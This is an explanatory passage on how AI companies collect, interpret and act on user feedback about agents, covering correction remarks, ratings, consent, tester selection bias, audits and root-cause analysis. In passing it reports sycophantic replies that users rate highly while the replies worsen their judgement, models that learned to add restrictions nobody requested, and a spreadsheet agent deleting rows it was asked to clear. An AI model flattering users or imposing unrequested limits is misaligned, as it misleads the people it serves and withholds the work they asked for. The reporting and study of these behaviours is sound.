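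Two models, the large Gemini 3 Flash and the small Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve each faulty answer, once with a simulated user's remark and once without. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real remarks from public conversations. The table shows the share of answers that each model fixed, as assessed by a third model.

| Model and data | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|
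| Large model, spoiled answers | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Small model, spoiled answers | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Large model, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Small model, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

Before using the real remarks, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed those that reflected only one person's wishes. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the remark is useful to that person but doesn't mean that everyone wants vegan pasta. A model classified only 47.9% of the remarks as applying to all users, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of the classifications in a sample.

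This filter may explain much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues didn't separate personal wishes from general faults, so their models may have learned to add restrictions that nobody had requested. That would hurt performance most on WildBench, where users already specify what they want. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that a model that learns to guess unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

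The other part of the reply is that an automated judge can miss many of the repairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the two revisions of each answer. In real conversations where only the revision made with the remark had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. It didn't necessarily choose the faulty answer in the remaining cases, because it could also declare a tie.

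One reason seems to be that, without a remark, the models made more changes to tone and formatting, which the judge tended to favour. Judges were also less accurate on problems they could not have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash acted as the judge, it chose the repaired answer 88% of the time for faults it could fix unaided, and 72% for faults it could fix only with a remark. A company that asks an AI judge "which answer is better?" may therefore discard good repairs. It should first check whether the specific complaint is gone, and assess general quality separately.

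The results for real conversations are much weaker evidence than those for spoiled answers. A model judged whether each problem was fixed, and on real conversations its judgements agreed only weakly with those of human reviewers, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). On spoiled answers, kappa was 0.81. The model also checked whether the revision did what the remark asked, which clearly favours the revision made with access to the remark.

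The study also only tested revising individual answers, without training. It is a good counterargument to one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, in which an automated scorer compared rewritten answers directly. It is weaker against the decline on WildBench, although an AI judge scored that test too. On the current evidence, remarks are useful for finding and fixing particular faults, but a company shouldn't train on them without first removing personal wishes.

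More specific feedback was also more useful. In a smaller test on spoiled answers, the small model fixed 49% with no feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong and 81% when told how to fix it. A thumbs-down indicates only that something was wrong, so a comment box beside it is worth having even if most people leave it empty.

### What users do next

Implicit signals also come from people who never rate or report anything. A company can collect some of these signals without reading anyone's work. Claude Code, for instance, sends Anthropic measurements of speed, reliability and usage patterns that don't include code or file paths.

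User behaviour is hard to interpret because people do the same thing for different reasons. A user who closes the window may have finished or given up. One who keeps a damaged spreadsheet may not have looked at it yet, and some customers thank an agent that has failed.

Edits and repeated requests are ambiguous too. In a pilot described by Anthropic (2026), Stanford researchers found that users set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations with Claude, and that people usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word. They also found that friction was common but often productive, because seeing a first attempt helped people explain what they wanted. An edited result may therefore mean that the collaboration is working.

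In the same pilot, researchers at Oxford found that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. If a company counted all pushback as failure, it would penalise an agent even when the agent was right to refuse, such as when a user asked it to delete the only copy of a file.

Combining signals makes them easier to interpret. For example, if a user undoes a change and a minute later makes the same request in different words, the agent probably misunderstood. Comparing undo rates across similar tasks also helps. If users of the spreadsheet agent undo 3% of formatting changes and 12% of requests to "clear" something, an engineer has a good reason to read the "clear" traces first, although the higher rate doesn't prove that there is a fault.

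### When approval and interests diverge

Even a perfect measure of approval would sometimes mislead a company, because people can approve of things that are bad for them.

Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to believe something false, leave a moral judgement to Claude or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But for all three kinds, the conversations with moderate or severe potential that users had rated received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for rated conversations.

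The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who had acted against their values, for example by sending a partner a message written by Claude and then regretting it, gave a thumbs-up much less often than average. This is partly because regret was often one of the signs used to identify these cases. It appears that ratings can reveal harm only if users have recognised it.

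The study can't show that the worrying answers caused the high ratings. People who want a firm verdict on their relationship may give high ratings whatever Claude replies, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of cause and effect. It reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either supported or criticised their behaviour.

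Participants rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the AI again. But those who received supportive replies felt 25–62% more "in the right" than those who received critical ones, and were 10–28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were smallest in the live conversations. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to either judgement, so making a sycophantic agent sound more formal probably won't help.

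The experiments included no neutral reply for comparison, so criticism may account for part of the difference. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined disputes don't have this problem, and the effects there were larger. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that people can prefer an answer that gives them worse advice.

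The same preference could distort ratings of agents. A message saying the spreadsheet is finished will probably please more people than one listing three doubtful cells, even though the second is more useful.

A company can reduce the problem by scoring other qualities alongside approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (a model that scores answers during training) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose among 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the average answer, so the preference model neither strongly reinforced nor corrected the tendency seen in the raw ratings.

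Asking for a second rating after users have had time to use the result would also be sensible. The conference organiser might have given the agent a thumbs-up on Monday and a thumbs-down on Wednesday. Tasks where the second rating is lower are especially worth investigating, because the agent's work on them looked better than it was. Even a later rating won't reflect harm that the user never discovers.

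### Consent and retention

A user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down may share much more than an opinion. The table summarises the terms Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026.

| What the user does | What the company may keep or use | How long it keeps the data | Whether it may train models on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates an answer in Claude on a business plan | The entire conversation, without raw content from connected services | Up to 5 years | Yes |
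| Sends `/feedback` in Claude Code | The full conversation, including code | 5 years | Yes, on business plans |
| Answers the Claude Code session survey | Only the rating | Not specified | No |
| Agrees to share the transcript after that survey | The conversation, the transcripts of any subagents and the session log | Up to 6 months | No |
| Rates an answer in ChatGPT or Codex on a personal plan | The entire conversation | Not specified | Yes |

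People who have opted out of training may be surprised that giving feedback can override their choice. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on a whole conversation if the user gives feedback on it, even if that user has opted out. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default, but makes an exception for feedback. It removes user and customer IDs before using the feedback, and the owner of a Team or Enterprise account can turn off the rating buttons for everyone on the account.

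Removing an ID doesn't remove the conversation's contents. If the conference organiser had pasted her list of 400 registrations into the chat, a thumbs-down could have sent every attendee's details to the company, and the attendees would have had no say. When a Claude Code user agrees to share a transcript after the survey, Anthropic removes known types of passwords for software services but uploads source code and file contents unchanged. Users may also find it hard to check what data a company has. According to *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, Claude Code had no web page where users could see their stored transcripts, and Codex and Gemini seemed to lack one too.

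The Claude Code survey is a good model for other companies because it asks for the rating first and the transcript separately, so users can give an opinion without handing over their work. But many ratings will arrive without a transcript. A company could collect some of the missing transcripts by showing users exactly what it would receive and letting them remove parts before sending it.

Keeping data only briefly protects users but makes late complaints harder to investigate. Anthropic normally keeps Claude Code data from business customers for 30 days, and the copy on the user's computer also expires after 30 days by default. By the time a customer discovers a fault while preparing quarterly accounts, both copies may be gone. A company could let testers save the trace of any task they are unsure about and decide later whether to send it.

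## Selection bias among testers and in what they report

Ratings, complaints and undo clicks come from particular people doing particular tasks, so a company can hear a lot about a minor fault and nothing about a serious one.

### From a failure to a report

Seven things have to happen before a failure enters the company's records:

1. The person is eligible, for example because they live in the right country and have the right plan.
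2. They join the trial.
3. They give the agent a task on which it could fail in this way.
4. The agent fails.
5. The person notices.
6. They report the failure.
7. They allow the company to use the data.

Each step has a probability, counted only among the cases that passed every earlier step. The expected number of reports is the number of sessions multiplied by all seven probabilities:

Expected reports = sessions × P(eligible) × P(joins) × P(attempts the task) × P(meets the failure) × P(notices) × P(reports) × P(allows use)

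"Sessions" here means all the sessions that the agent's intended users would run during the trial. If a company counts only the sessions its testers ran, the first two probabilities are 1, but who was eligible and who joined still affect all the other probabilities.

Suppose testers run 20,000 sessions with an agent that uses websites, and all of them let the company use their data. In 2% of sessions the agent freezes halfway through a form, which testers notice 90% of the time. In another 2% it copies a number wrongly, which testers notice only 10% of the time. Testers report 5% of the failures they notice. The agent also pays some bills twice, but only on banking sites, which the company told testers to avoid.

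| | Freezes halfway | Copies a figure wrongly | Pays a bill twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with the failure | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Failures that users notice | 360 | 40 | 0 |
| Expected reports | 18 | 2 | 0 |

Freezing and miscopying are equally common, but the company should expect nine times as many reports of freezing. An engineer who works through complaints in order of volume would fix the freezing first, although a wrong figure that nobody notices could do more harm. The company also has about a 14% chance of receiving no reports of wrong figures.

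Multiplying the average rates for each step can give the wrong answer, because people who do well at one step often do well at others. Suppose half the testers are careful people who notice 80% of failures and report 10% of those, while the other half notice 20% and report 2% of those. Averaging the two groups gives a 50% chance of noticing a failure and a 6% chance of reporting a noticed failure, so the company would expect reports of 3% of failures. It would actually get reports of 4.2%, about 95% of them from the careful half.

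### What a lack of reports can rule out

If someone checks *n* sessions and finds no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This statistical shortcut is called the rule of three.

The rule comes from finding the highest failure rate at which a clean record is still plausible. If the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p* this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3.

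With no failures in 20,000 sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700. But this bound holds only if someone observed every session in full and could recognise the failure. If users would report only 5% of failures, 20,000 sessions without a report provide about as much evidence as 1,000 fully observed sessions without a failure, and the bound rises to about 1 in 330.

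Users notice 10% of the miscopied figures and report 5% of those, so the company hears of only 0.5%. If it received no reports, it could rule out only miscopying rates above about 1 in 33. No number of sessions would let it put a bound on the rate of double payments, because testers never visit the sites where they happen.

The rule also holds only if sessions are independent. If 500 people ran the 20,000 sessions and the failure depends on the person rather than the task, the company has effectively checked 500 cases. It can conclude only that the failure affects fewer than about 1 in 170 people.

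### Who joins

Companies often know little about people who could have tried an agent but didn't. Microsoft, however, had records for all its engineers. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) used these records to study who tried Copilot CLI, a coding agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, in the first four months of 2026.

Colleagues' use of the agent was the strongest predictor of whether an engineer would try it. When more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager had used the agent in the previous two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher than when none had. That increase would raise a 2% chance of starting in a given week to about 6%. The odds were 83% higher for heavy users of an earlier Copilot tool than for people who had never used it, and 34% higher for the busiest coders than for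 those who had recently submitted no code. Engineers in the two most junior grades had odds 13–14% lower than mid-level engineers.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues can't tell whether people copied their coworkers or similar people happened to work together. Either way, a trial that spreads by word of mouth tends to attract groups of people who do similar work, so a hundred testers from five teams will probably reveal fewer kinds of failure than a hundred strangers.

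The engineers who stayed also differed from those who first tried the agent. The study counted engineers as staying if they used the agent on at least 5 of their first 14 days. Those who had used the earlier Copilot tool were more likely to try the new agent, but their odds of staying were 12–15% lower, perhaps because they could return to a familiar tool. A company that interviews only its current testers will miss those who left, so it should contact some of them too.

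The mix of people also changes as a trial grows. An earlier study of the code editor Cursor found that productivity gains faded within a few months. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that less enthusiastic users may have joined later and lowered the average, even if nobody's results got worse. For the same reason, a company that widens access could see its complaint rate rise without any change in the agent.

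*Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) examines a shopping assistant that 6.1% of a platform's users had adopted by July 2025. Adoption was higher among older users and women, so early users are not always young programmers. Adopters also spent more than twice as long on the platform as other users, so the company would probably have learned little from them about how the assistant handles newcomers.

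Business customers can also dominate the data. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that 17.3% of OpenAI's active users in organisations had used its coding agent, Codex, in the previous 28 days, compared with under 1% of its individual users. Early business adopters aren't typical either. In *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), the first US public companies to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more highly valued than average.

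### Which tasks people bring

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had trouble with the selection of both people and tasks. In early 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers, who listed real tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

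*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that when METR repeated the trial with newer tools, starting in August 2025, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others.

Some developers who did take part withheld tasks. In surveys by METR (2026), 30–50% of developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

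The second trial included 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the people and tasks most likely to benefit were missing. This is reasonable, but the trial can't show how much larger they were, and both intervals include a slowdown.

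When a company tests an agent in a preview, cautious testers keep back the harder jobs, which makes the agent look more reliable than it would if people gave it all their work. This is the opposite of what happened with METR's developers, who withheld tasks because they trusted AI with them.

Assigning the task is one way to avoid this. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This design prevents people from picking tasks that favour one model, but the result applies to a single task, and people still choose whether to take part.

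### Who meets failures and who notices them

Even on similar tasks, some users have more trouble than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people. An AI model read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task. Job titles didn't determine this rating, so an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she told Claude exactly which accounting rules a script had to follow.

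A session counted as a verified success if the model classified the user's goal as achieved and found hard evidence for it, such as passing tests. Novices achieved this in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices were also less likely to have at least partial success (77% of sessions, compared with 91–92%). Anthropic adjusted these figures for differences in the type, subject and estimated value of the work.

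Novices were also more likely to give up. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Anthropic didn't measure complaints, but people who have given up seem unlikely to write a detailed bug report. A company may therefore get the fewest reports from the users its agent fails most often.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of a novice was that Claude often corrected the user, which may happen more when a session is going badly. The measure of success could also favour people who say when a task has succeeded. Managers had the highest rate of verified success in coding sessions, and Anthropic suggests that they may simply be more likely to say when they have got what they asked for.

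Success varies with experience of the product as well as knowledge of the task. PPC Land reports another Anthropic analysis, in which people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even on similar tasks. They may have learned to use it better. But people who had poor results may also have stopped using Claude before six months, which would produce the same pattern.

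Experienced users also supervise agents differently. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions behind them. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had completed about ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

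New users therefore tend to check actions before they happen, while experienced users tend to step in once the agent is working. A new user has a better chance of stopping a single bad command, if they understand it, but an experienced user may be better at seeing that the whole approach is wrong. Some of the difference is due to Claude Code requiring approval by default at the time, and experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

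Not every interruption indicates a failure, either. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, but in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone. If a company treated every interruption as a failure, its agent would appear to get worse as its users gained experience.

Testers can miss even obvious dangers. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Because testers can become less likely to notice failures as a session goes on, a company should expect to hear too little about failures late in long tasks.

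The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users. But real users' attention varies too. They approve almost every request for a single action, yet reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Plans are easier to judge, and users see fewer of them.

People may also forgive failures they do notice. The participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) had never used an agent before, and were charitable about the two they tried even when tasks failed. Novelty may partly explain this, so a company whose testers are all new to agents should wait a few weeks before relying on their enthusiasm.

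### Who answers and whose data the company can use

Surveys are also subject to selection bias. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the benefits of AI, only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, but the rate was far higher among its own staff and their contacts. METR's staff also reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial in which developers had misjudged their own speed. The result of such a survey can therefore depend a good deal on how many of the surveyors' colleagues and friends are in the sample.

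Extreme answers deserve particular suspicion. Seven people gave answers on two or more of METR's measures implying that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

Requiring permission to use data can exclude whole groups of customers from an analysis. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a project that analysed about 250,000 Claude Code conversations, all from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The project left out Team and Enterprise customers, as well as developers who connect their own software to Claude. Analysing these conversations would therefore miss any failure that occurs only in large companies' systems.

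### Changing who takes part

A quota reserves places in a trial for particular kinds of people, such as accountants or people over 65. It guarantees that the company hears from these groups, but the accountants who volunteer may still be more confident with software than those who don't.

Job title may also be the wrong basis for a quota. In Anthropic's study, people in software occupations had verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other occupations. Knowledge of the task made a much bigger difference. A company should therefore ask applicants how well they know the work they plan to delegate, and reserve places for some who don't know it well.

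Quotas also go out of date. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. A test group that matched Anthropic's users in October would have been a poor match by April.

If a company invites testers at random from everyone eligible, it can compare those who accept with those who decline, using facts it already has, such as their plan and past usage. But if only 2% accept, the sample still consists almost entirely of people who are unusually willing to take part.

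Better pay and less work can get more people to agree to take part. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. It has also considered assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none, which would give developers less reason to withhold individual tasks. But more people might then refuse to take part, and the trial would be less able to detect a real effect.

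The company can also ask for a rating after randomly chosen sessions, which brings in users who would never have thought of leaving one. In the web agent example, suppose the company asks after 2,000 of the 20,000 sessions and 30% of users answer. It can expect about 11 reports of freezing and 1 of a wrong figure, which is about six times as many reports per session as it would get by waiting for complaints.

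However, the ratio between the two is still nine to one. Prompting makes people more likely to report what they have noticed, but doesn't help them notice anything. Prompts work better if they give people something to check, such as "Does the total on the form match your invoice?" The company should also call or pay a few of the users who ignored the prompt, to find out whether their experience was different.

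### Auditing sessions that nobody reported

In an audit, the company draws a random sample of sessions without a report, and a person or an AI model looks for failures in the traces. If the company audits 1,000 such sessions in the web agent example, it should find about 19 cases of freezing and 20 wrong figures, provided the auditor catches them all. This would show that the two failures are about equally common, even though users sent 18 complaints about freezing and only 2 about wrong figures.

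An audit also shows how many errors go unreported. Twenty wrong figures in 1,000 sessions suggest about 400 in the whole trial. The company received only two reports, or roughly one for every 200 wrong figures. These estimates are rough because a count of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 1.2% and 3.1%.

The trace may lack the evidence an auditor needs. Anthropic can see whether tests passed during a Claude Code session, but not whether the user later threw the code away. To detect some failures, the company has to ask the user or check another record, such as a bank statement.

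A model is cheaper than a human auditor but makes its own mistakes. Suppose it catches 90% of wrong figures and raises a false alarm in 1% of sessions that have no wrong figures. In a sample of 1,000 sessions with 20 wrong figures, it would find 18 and raise about 10 false alarms. A person should therefore check the sessions it flags and some of those it passes. A company can also compare the model's labels with automatic records. When Anthropic's classifier labelled a session as writing or changing code, such records showed code changes more than 90% of the time.

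The wording of the auditor's instructions also affects what it reports. Anthropic warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will always find one, however minor. It recommends including an option such as "nothing notable", or having a separate classifier pick out the relevant conversations first.

Privacy rules can hide rare failures from an audit. Anthropic's research tool sorts conversations into groups and discards any group with too few users or conversations, to help prevent anyone from being identified. Anthropic plans to raise these minimums substantially. But a serious failure that affected three people would disappear from the results. Companies need another way to find these cases, such as an urgent reporting channel that a person reads.

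### Weighting the answers

If some groups respond more often than others, a company can adjust for this by weighting each answer by 1 divided by the group's response rate. An answer from a group with a 10% response rate therefore counts ten times.

Suppose the company asks 1,000 users whether the agent gave them a wrong result. Half of the developers answer, but only a tenth of the office staff do.

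| | Asked | Answered | Said the result was wrong | Weight | Weighted number of wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 200 | 100 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Office staff | 800 | 80 | 24 | 10 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 34 | | 260 |

Of the 180 people who answered, 34 (19%) reported a wrong result. Weighting the answers raises the estimate to 260 of 1,000 (26%), because office staff had more problems and were less likely to answer.

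The correction makes the estimate less precise, because 80 people now account for four-fifths of it. By a standard approximation, these 180 answers are about as informative as 119 from a simple random sample. If only eight office staff had answered, each would have had a weight of 100, and one mistaken answer would have moved the overall estimate by ten percentage points.

Weighting fails when a group is absent. Suppose the company has another 250 users who rely on screen readers, and none of them answers. Their response rate is zero, so the company can't calculate a weight by dividing by it. Even if the estimate for the other 1,000 users is right, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 21%, if the agent never fails the missing users, to 41%, if it always does. The company can narrow that range only by testing the agent with some of those users.

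An analysis can assume a value for the missing group, but the assumption may then determine the answer. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an analyst assigned assumed values to the kinds of developers and tasks missing from METR's second trial, and the estimated speedup rose from about 6% to 20%. The analyst deliberately chose high values to explore how much selection could matter, so the 20% is best read as a sensitivity test.

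A less obvious problem arises when the decision to answer depends on the outcome itself. Weighting assumes that, within each group, people who answer have had the same experiences as those who don't. The company can't check this from the answers, because different situations could have produced exactly the same ones:

- The agent gave 160 of the 800 office staff a wrong result. Angry users were more likely to answer, so 15% of those 160 responded, compared with 8.75% of the rest. The true rate across all 1,000 users is 18%.
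- The agent gave 400 of the 800 a wrong result. Many of them gave up on the agent and ignored the survey, so only 6% responded, compared with 14% of the rest. The true rate across all 1,000 users is 42%.

In both cases, 24 office staff report a wrong result and 56 report a good one, and the weighted estimate is 26%. Splitting the staff into finer groups by age or job wouldn't help unless it also explained why angry or disappointed users behaved differently. Auditing even 100 sessions from the 720 office staff who didn't answer would probably show which case is true, because 19% of those staff had a wrong result in one case and 52% in the other.

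### Choosing testers who are not typical

A representative sample is best for estimating how often an agent fails, but a small group of experts who are nothing like its ordinary users may be better for discovering that a failure exists.

Experts can raise several of the probabilities in the chain at once. In the web agent example, an ordinary session has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a report of a wrong figure. Suppose an expert chooses long, badly scanned invoices, on which the agent miscopies a figure 10% of the time. She checks every number, catches 80% of the errors and reports all of them. Each of her sessions then has an 8% chance of producing a report, 800 times the chance for an ordinary session. Experts can also try tasks that are too risky for volunteers, such as paying bills from a test bank account.

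But the company can't use the 8% to estimate how often ordinary users get a wrong figure, because the expert chose invoices that were likely to cause errors. Once she has found the failure, the company can audit randomly chosen sessions to measure how common it is.

Experts also miss some problems, because they tend to give precise instructions and rescue tasks that are going wrong. In Anthropic's study, experts reached verified success in 15% of the sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 4% for novices. When the conference organiser told the spreadsheet agent to "clear" the bookings, it deleted rows. An expert would probably have asked it to empty the hotel cells, and might never have discovered the problem. A company that invites experts should therefore also watch some novices use the agent and let them word their own requests.

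## Tracing reports to a cause and choosing a fix

Users report symptoms, and engineers have to work back from them to a cause. A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Group the reports that may share a cause, and decide which group to investigate first.
2. Attach the trace of the run to each report.
3. Reproduce the failure from the same request and files, on the same version of the agent.
4. Isolate the layer at fault: the model, its instructions, its tools, or the infrastructure (the servers, caches and stored sessions that keep the agent running).
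5. Fix that layer.
6. Keep the case as a permanent test, so that a later change can't quietly bring the fault back.

Engineers often return to the first step after the second, because the traces may show that two groups of complaints have the same cause.

### Grouping reports

OpenAI's feedback used to be scattered across spreadsheets and separate teams' databases. In a 2026 talk at a conference run by Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI, Stuart Sy, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, described how the company merged it. The merged system covers message ratings, support tickets, sales calls, interviews and social media posts, and records the source of each item. Each channel overrepresents certain people, such as developers on Reddit and X and important accounts in sales calls. Knowing the source lets OpenAI count reports of a fault across every channel without mistaking a burst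 of Reddit posts for the view of all users.

A model sorts each piece of feedback into a fixed hierarchy of categories. Complaints about the goblins in ChatGPT's answers, for example, might go under response quality, then relevance, then style. This lets teams compare trends, but no category would be specific to goblins. OpenAI therefore also searches recent feedback for clusters of comments with similar meanings, whether or not they fit a category.

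Staff can also start from a single complaint. In one case, someone forwarded a screenshot of an image that had displayed strangely in ChatGPT's voice mode, without explaining how to reproduce the problem. Codex found related feedback and the relevant logs, traced the fault to the code and proposed a change. This is presumably one of the system's best cases. ZenML's *Scaling User Feedback Analysis with LLM-Powered Classification and Clustering* (2026) notes that the talk left out how many of these automatic fixes engineers accept.

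OpenAI (2025) had earlier described its own tool for analysing millions of support tickets a year. Staff compared the tool's classifications with manual ones and found that they agreed, though OpenAI gives no figures. When business customers were slow to adopt connectors, which link ChatGPT to other software, the tickets pointed to a buggy set-up process, which adoption data alone would not have shown.

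### Ranking by severity as well as count

The number of reports is a poor guide to what to fix first. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) began with 6,051 closed bug reports about Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They discarded more than a third, including duplicates and reports that concerned abandoned features or described no real defect. Only 66 (1.7%) of the remaining 3,864 concerned security, such as ways for an agent to reach files outside its permitted folder, so a team that fixed the most frequently reported kinds of problem first would have reached these last.

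The company can rank faults better by multiplying the number of sessions each one affects by the typical harm to the user. It should estimate the number of sessions from an audit instead of the reports. The table uses the earlier example of the invented web agent, which froze and miscopied figures equally often, and adds a third fault.

| Fault | Reports | Sessions affected | Typical cost to the user | Total cost |
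|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes halfway through a form | 18 | 400 | 5 minutes to start again | 33 hours |
| Copies a figure wrongly | 2 | 400 | 1 hour to find and correct it | 400 hours |
| Sends an invoice to the wrong company | 1 | Unknown | Private data that nobody can recall | Not measurable in hours |

Freezing has the most reports, but the wrong figures do users twelve times as much harm. This calculation doesn't work for the misdirected invoice. A single credible report of a leak, an unwanted payment or permanently lost data should go straight to an engineer, who can suspend the affected ability while investigating.

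Many companies score severity on a scale, such as 1 to 5, because they can't put a cost on every fault. They shouldn't multiply these scores by the number of sessions, because that would treat a 4 as only twice as bad as a 2 when it may be a hundred times as harmful.

### Finding the layer at fault

Reproducing an agent's failure usually takes several attempts, because the same request can produce different actions each time. A single clean run is therefore weak evidence that the fault is absent. If a fault appears in one run in five, an engineer needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

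Once the failure appears reliably, the engineer can change one layer at a time and see whether it goes away.

| Suspected layer | What to change | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Use another model in the same harness | The failure disappears |
| Instructions | Remove one line at a time | The failure disappears with a particular line |
| Tools | Replace a tool's result with one known to be correct | The agent completes the task |
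| Infrastructure | Run the same inputs on an earlier build, or in a fresh session | The failure disappears |

These results need careful interpretation because a different model may simply cope better with a bad tool. A more cautious model might have asked before deleting the conference organiser's rows, but the spreadsheet agent would still have needed a tool for emptying cells.

Faults in AI agents often come from the software around the model. In the bug reports that Zhang, Uddin and colleagues studied, 21.4% of faults came from errors in connecting to other services and 15.9% from configuration errors. The model's own behaviour caused only 10%, ranging from 7% for Claude Code to 15% for Codex. The model's true share is probably higher, because users rarely reported an occasional wrong answer and the researchers generally didn't count one as a bug.

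Even with a complete trace, it can be hard to find where a run went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), people examined 1,140 failed runs and marked the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. In half the runs, at least 48 steps followed that error. In one run, an agent planning a trip recorded a nightly hotel price as the price for two nights. The agent later checked the budget and corrected a different mistake, but kept the wrong hotel total. An engineer who read only the last few steps would have seen this check and could have missed the hotel error.

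The best of six automatic methods found the exact step in only 24.1% of runs, though all six used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger one might do better. People also found this difficult. Two people marking the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. Naming the type of failure is also hard to automate. The method in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) was right in 42–46% of cases, compared with 18–21% for a simpler method.

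An engineer should therefore treat a model's diagnosis as a hypothesis and test it. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, a method that edits a suspect step and checks whether the failure disappears. In the travel example, the engineer would correct the hotel price and let the agent continue from there. If the final budget is right in most runs with the correction and wrong in most runs without it, the price was the cause.

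### Choosing the fix and keeping the test

If a fault began with a recent change, the quickest fix is usually to undo that change and continue the investigation afterwards. Otherwise, the company may need a temporary fix, such as the spreadsheet agent's approval step, until engineers finish the lasting one.

The permanent test should preserve whatever triggered the failure. Besides the request and files, that may include the agent's stored memory, the length of the conversation or a long pause in the middle. Engineers should replace personal details with invented ones, then run the test on the old version before the fixed one. If the old version passes, the test doesn't capture the fault.

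A fix can pass its tests without making users better off. Sy considered a problem closed when reports of it fell after the release and a related measure of the product improved. Arize sensibly suggests also dividing the number of reports by usage, and watching neighbouring categories in case the complaints have only moved to another label.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

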